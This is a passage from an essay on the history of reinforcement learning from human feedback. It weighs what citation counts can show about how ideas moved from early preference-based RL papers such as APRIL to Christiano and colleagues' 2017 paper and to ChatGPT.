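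The 2024 AAAI award went to a closely related 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of people's behaviour rather than from their ratings or comparisons. The paper is as old as TAMER, and the judges gave its value for aligning AI with people as one of several reasons for the award.

Knox shared an Outstanding Paper Award at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025, for new work on a subject Knox has studied since 2008, not for TAMER. Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives A Reinforcement Learning Conference Outstanding Paper Award* describes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's own. In a small study, experts who could see this measure were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that produced good policies.

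The biggest award, the 2024 Turing Award with its $1 million prize, was for reinforcement learning as a whole. ACM, the main international society for computing, gave it in March 2025 to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who had developed the field's foundations since the 1980s (ACM, 2025). In its announcement, ACM presents ChatGPT as a major achievement of the field and briefly explains RLHF, but doesn't name Christiano, his co-authors or anyone else who developed RLHF.

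It is reasonable to give Barto and Sutton some of the credit for ChatGPT. The society lists policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase its reward, among their contributions, and InstructGPT's final training stage used such an algorithm. The precursors addressed the separate question of where the reward should come from, and nobody received a share of the prize for that work.

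## What can citation counts show about the movement of ideas?

A citation count shows how many later works cite a paper, but not whether their authors learned anything from it. Methods and concepts can also pass between research groups without a citation. Tracing influence therefore requires other evidence, such as drafts, dates and what authors say about their sources. This evidence suggests that Christiano and colleagues borrowed some techniques for their 2017 paper from earlier preference-based reinforcement learning papers, but that their wish to train AI systems on human judgements came at least partly from elsewhere.

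### Why authors cite

In the traditional view, a citation acknowledges an intellectual debt. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientific findings belong to the whole community, which leaves recognition as the discoverer's main reward. Later writers concluded that anyone who uses a colleague's work should cite it. If everyone did so, citation counts would be a fair measure of influence.

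Another sociologist, Nigel Gilbert, offered a different explanation in 1977. He argued that authors cite papers their readers already respect, to persuade those readers that their own results are valid, original and important. The choice of papers also shows which part of the research community an author sides with. Someone who has to convince sceptical reviewers might cite a famous OpenAI paper, even if the idea came from a little-known workshop paper.

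These accounts are compatible, since an author who drew on several papers can choose to cite the most impressive one. But they lead to different expectations about the precursors. If authors mainly cite to acknowledge work they used, ChatGPT should have led only people who used APRIL's methods to cite it more. If they mainly cite to persuade, ChatGPT's fame gave them a good reason to cite the 2017 paper, the best-known ancestor of RLHF, and hardly any reason to cite APRIL.

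In 1978 the information scientist Henry Small proposed that a much-cited paper becomes a symbol for a concept. He studied highly cited chemistry papers and found that, on average, 87% of the passages citing a paper used it for the same idea. The DPO paper seems to cite Busa-Fekete and colleagues as a symbol for PbRL in general.

A citation count gives every reference the same weight, but authors say their references differ in importance. In *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated every reference in one of their own papers. They gave higher ratings to works they had cited for concepts or methods than to works they had cited for general background.

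### Do the errors average out?

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, persistent critics of citation analysis, read 15 papers on the history of genetics and worked out which earlier research each one relied on. They found that the papers' reference lists covered only about 30% of that research. They also objected that citation counts leave out informal influences, such as conversations, and mix together citations made for very different reasons.

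Defenders replied that such errors matter less in large samples, because the citations some authors leave out are offset by those others give too freely. Van Raan, who named the sleeping beauties, argued that authors' reasons for citing are not so random that citations lose their value as a measure of impact. He thought counts worked best for a research group's whole output over many years, but conceded that they are much less reliable for an individual.

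The reply is reasonable for large samples but doesn't help much with a few papers. Suppose 30% of citations reflect a real intellectual debt. In a sample of 10,000 citations, between 2,900 and 3,100 would nearly always reflect one. Among the 31 citations that the 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues received in 2023–2025, the number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 14.

Averaging also removes only random errors. None of the four main papers that applied RLHF to language models cited the precursors. If a hundred more teams also omit them, a larger sample will contain the same bias. The bias might cancel out in a comparison of two equally neglected papers, but here it lowers the precursors' counts and raises the 2017 paper's.

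In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) go much further than van Raan by treating a citation count as a "community verdict" on a paper. They trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had far more citations. Their larger model, given little more than the titles and abstracts, chose correctly for 83.5% of the computer science pairs. GPT-5.4 reached 87.5% without this training.

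Citation counts therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn, but a paper's topic seems to be a large part of that pattern. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model favours a paper on optimisation because that subject stays relevant for longer. A title and abstract may also convey the quality of an idea, so the result doesn't prove that citations only reflect fashion. But predictions that are right five times out of six can't establish whether an idea from Paris in 2012 reached San Francisco in 2017.

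### Influence without citation

Engineers who use Newton's laws don't cite Newton. Merton used the term obliteration by incorporation for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source and eventually forget who the source was. In 2024 Xiangyi Meng, Onur Varol and Albert-László Barabási used software to search the full text of papers for what they called hidden citations, where authors clearly credit a discovery but don't list the paper that reported it. For influential discoveries, hidden citations outnumbered ordinary ones.

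Ideas in RLHF research have sometimes spread without being cited. Ziegler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula without crediting it, and Bai and colleagues did not cite the 2017 paper. Two members of Bai's team had co-written that paper, so its influence on their work is as certain as such influence can be, but its citation count does not reflect this.

Obliteration by incorporation fits Bradley and Terry better than it fits the precursors, whose citation counts stayed flat. Bradley and Terry's formula is in textbooks, so an author can reasonably assume that readers know it. APRIL was never that familiar. If its ideas spread without credit, that is more likely because people met them in the 2017 paper and didn't look further back.

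### Citation without influence

In 2003, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to detect references that authors had copied from other reference lists. Among about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper, they found 196 with misprints, but only 45 distinct misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. Since 78 people are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, most of them had presumably copied it.

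If 45 authors made their own mistakes and the other 151 copied one, only about 23% of the authors with misprints had written the reference from the original paper. With a refined model, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. That estimate is probably too low, because a careful reader may still copy the details from another paper's reference list to save typing, so the result is better evidence of how people compile references than of how much they read.

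The test would not work well on the precursors. At the same misprint rate of about 4.6%, APRIL's reported 126 citations would contain only about six misprints, too few to show a pattern.

Language models could also lead authors to cite papers they have not read. Andres Algaba and colleagues reported in 2025 that they asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. It produced 274,951 references, some of which did not exist. Compared with human authors, it favoured highly cited papers, more recent papers and papers with shorter titles. An author who accepted such suggestions would be more likely to cite the 2017 paper than APRIL, which would widen the gap between their citation counts. However, the experiment did not test whether such suggestions end up in published papers, and newer assistants can search for papers rather than recall them.

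### Four histories behind one citation

Suppose a chatbot paper from 2024 cites APRIL. The citation could have come about in at least four ways, and it would add one to APRIL's count in every case.

| History | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transmission | The team read APRIL and adopted its rule for choosing questions | Early notes that mention APRIL, or the same unusual details |
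| Transmission through an intermediate paper | The team built on the 2017 paper and found APRIL in its reference list | Details that appear in the 2017 paper but not in APRIL |
| Independent invention with later acknowledgement | The team devised the method itself, and a reviewer then pointed out APRIL | An early draft that describes the method without citing APRIL |
| Common source | Both groups learned from older work, such as the Bradley–Terry model | The same formula, but little else in common |

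Authors' testimony is the most direct evidence, but people forget where they first met an idea, and they may prefer to believe it was their own. Dated drafts are more reliable. Preprint servers keep old versions of papers, so anyone can check whether a citation was in the first version or appeared after review.

Shared details help trace an idea only if they are unusual. Two teams that both ask people to choose the better of two options probably arrived at that sensible method independently. If both also used the same odd constant, copying would be a much better explanation. Job changes also help trace ideas, because researchers take knowledge with them that reference lists don't record.

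The wording around a citation can show whether a paper used a method or only mentioned it, but Harwood (2009) warns that the text alone may not reveal why someone cited a work. The text can still give some indication of a reference's importance. In ratings by 49 psychologists, a reference's location, its length and how often the author repeated it all predicted its importance, though less well for self-citations.

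By that measure, some precursors mattered more to Christiano and colleagues than others. In the February 2023 version of their paper, they mention Wilson and colleagues' paper at least six times and APRIL at least four times, mostly to explain what they kept or changed. They mention the workshop survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz once, in the middle of a list of ten. A citation database counts one citation for each of the three papers.

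Even a detailed discussion of a cited paper may be inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues describe APRIL's features as hand-coded, which doesn't fit the general method very well. Akrour and colleagues used software to group the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, then described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. They stressed that this required no knowledge of the task.

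### Where the 2017 team got its ideas

The earliest clue is an essay on Christiano's blog, *Efficient feedback*. The essay is undated, but the blog's index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists its last update as 2 February 2016, so he probably wrote the essay before then. He imagines a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People rate its answers, an "evaluator" learns to predict the ratings, and the system trains against the evaluator while both continue to improve. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in a very similar way.

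Christiano also considers replacing ratings with comparisons. He says one advantage is that people can become stricter as the answers get better, whereas somebody would have to keep adjusting a fixed scale. He relates his proposal to the standard topics of choosing the most informative examples to label and learning from partly labelled data. He doesn't mention PbRL, although APRIL had been in print for more than three years.

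He may therefore have arrived at the central idea on his own. The omission doesn't prove this, since bloggers aren't expected to survey the literature, and he may have known the early papers but not thought them worth mentioning. But the essay does show that he worked on human feedback because he wanted to keep future AI systems under human control, whereas Akrour and colleagues wanted to program swarms of robots whose behaviour an expert could judge but not specify.

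In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) dates his first post on the subject to 2015. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using simulated answers instead of human ones, much as the APRIL and Wilson experiments had done. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

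He names no academic precursor in his account, but he wrote it to argue that the research had done more good than harm, so he had little reason to include one. He was also recalling events from more than five years earlier, and he published the account two months after ChatGPT's release, when people were already arguing about who deserved praise or blame for RLHF.

Christiano and colleagues said in the 2017 conference version of their paper that they had drawn on work by Akrour's group and by Wilson and colleagues, so these citations were not added later. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also acknowledged earlier work on human feedback and linked to it.

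It is still unclear when the team read the early papers. They acknowledge that their work resembles APRIL, but they may have started from it or only noticed the similarity while writing up their results. Early drafts and project notes would probably settle the question, but none seem to be public.

None of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper had co-written any of the nine precursors, so nobody brought the methods from an earlier job. However, Jan Leike had co-written a 2016 paper on agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, which is close to APRIL's problem of having to limit its questions. Leike doesn't seem to have published his own account of how the 2017 paper came about.

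The team also thanked nine people for reading drafts. Two of them, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, had co-written a 2016 paper on learning rewards from people's scores, which the 2017 paper cites in the same list as the precursors. They would have been well placed to suggest older references, although there is no record that they did.

The most plausible reading is that Christiano came to the general idea mostly by himself and the team then took the format of its questions from Wilson and colleagues. It is less certain whether APRIL influenced the algorithm or only resembled it.

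### One choice compared

Both groups needed a penalty for wrong predictions and had several to choose from, so the penalty is a good place to look for copying. Akrour and colleagues penalised any lead of less than 1 for the preferred run, while the 2017 team used the Bradley–Terry formula and allowed for 10% of answers being random.

| Lead of the run the person preferred | Akrour's penalty | Bradley–Terry penalty | Bradley–Terry penalty with 10% random answers |
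|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| −10 | 11 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The columns use different scales, so only their shapes are comparable. They differ most in the last row. Suppose a tired contractor clicks on the wrong clip when the model assigns a high probability to the other clip being better. That one click could distort the scores badly under the first two penalties, but the third penalty never exceeds about 3.

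In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues credit the formula to Bradley and Terry and describe it as a special case of a rule psychologists use to model choices. They therefore didn't copy this part from APRIL.

The two groups also chose their questions differently. APRIL's expert compared each new run with the best one so far, and its rule for choosing runs favoured those that might be a big improvement. Suppose the best run so far is worth 6, and the agent can show the expert either a run that is certainly worth 7 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The agent keeps the better run after the comparison, so the risky run would leave it with 10 or 6, an average of 8, while the safe run would leave it with 7. APRIL would therefore show the expert the risky run.

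"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used a simpler rule, which chose clips for people to compare based only on disagreement among its reward networks. The networks might disagree strongly about two clips of a robot lying on the floor, even though a person's answer would be of little use. The paper describes this rule as similar to one in a 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues.

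APRIL's principle wasn't entirely new either. Akrour and colleagues had adapted it from research on recommendation systems, which must learn a customer's tastes from a few choices. A history of RLHF that went back only as far as the nine precursors would fail to credit that research, just as a history that starts in 2017 fails to credit the precursors.

### Credit for the idea and credit for the scale

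The NeurIPS referees for the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues disagreed about how much it added. In the published reviews, one recommended acceptance and correctly predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention. Another called the method a trivial extension of existing ones to much larger problems. A third hesitated because the paper seemed too close to earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning, especially a 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues.

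In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues mostly agreed with the sceptics about the idea, but claimed to have provided the first evidence that such methods could work economically with modern reinforcement learning. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. While a person taught the simulated robot to backflip, the robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours. When OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, the result was less elegant.

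"Trivial" also seems wrong in hindsight, since nobody could have been sure of one of the results without testing it. On the continuous robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that a network trained to predict comparisons did much better than one trained to predict exact scores, because the size of the rewards varied widely.

John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, divides the credit in a similar way. In an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he said there had been papers on the subject "for a while", but that the 2017 paper was the first to look similar to what OpenAI was doing at the time of the interview. He joined in after seeing the company's later work on summarisation. The earlier papers therefore influenced ChatGPT mainly through the 2017 paper, and Schulman's team could have used their ideas without reading any of them.

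A citation of the 2017 paper may credit the general idea, the large-scale demonstration or both, and the count doesn't separate them. To tell them apart, a reader could sort the citing sentences by hand. The 2017 paper has earned its citations if most of those sentences refer to deep networks or to the specific algorithm, but earlier papers have lost credit they deserve if most credit it with inventing the idea of learning from human preferences.

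The credit the idea deserves also depends on how hard it was to think of. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, in a chapter called "How Paul invented RLHF", Christiano said RLHF was very simple and would probably have happened anyway, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". If he is right, a resemblance between two RLHF papers is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups with introducing PbRL independently in 2011, which supports his view.

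It is less clear that someone else would soon have made the idea work at scale. In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano doubted that the world would have gone without RLHF. One commenter objected that Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The commenter wanted to see RLHF teams with no link to Christiano or his colleagues. Citation counts could not identify such teams, because a team that developed RLHF independently would probably still cite the 2017 paper.
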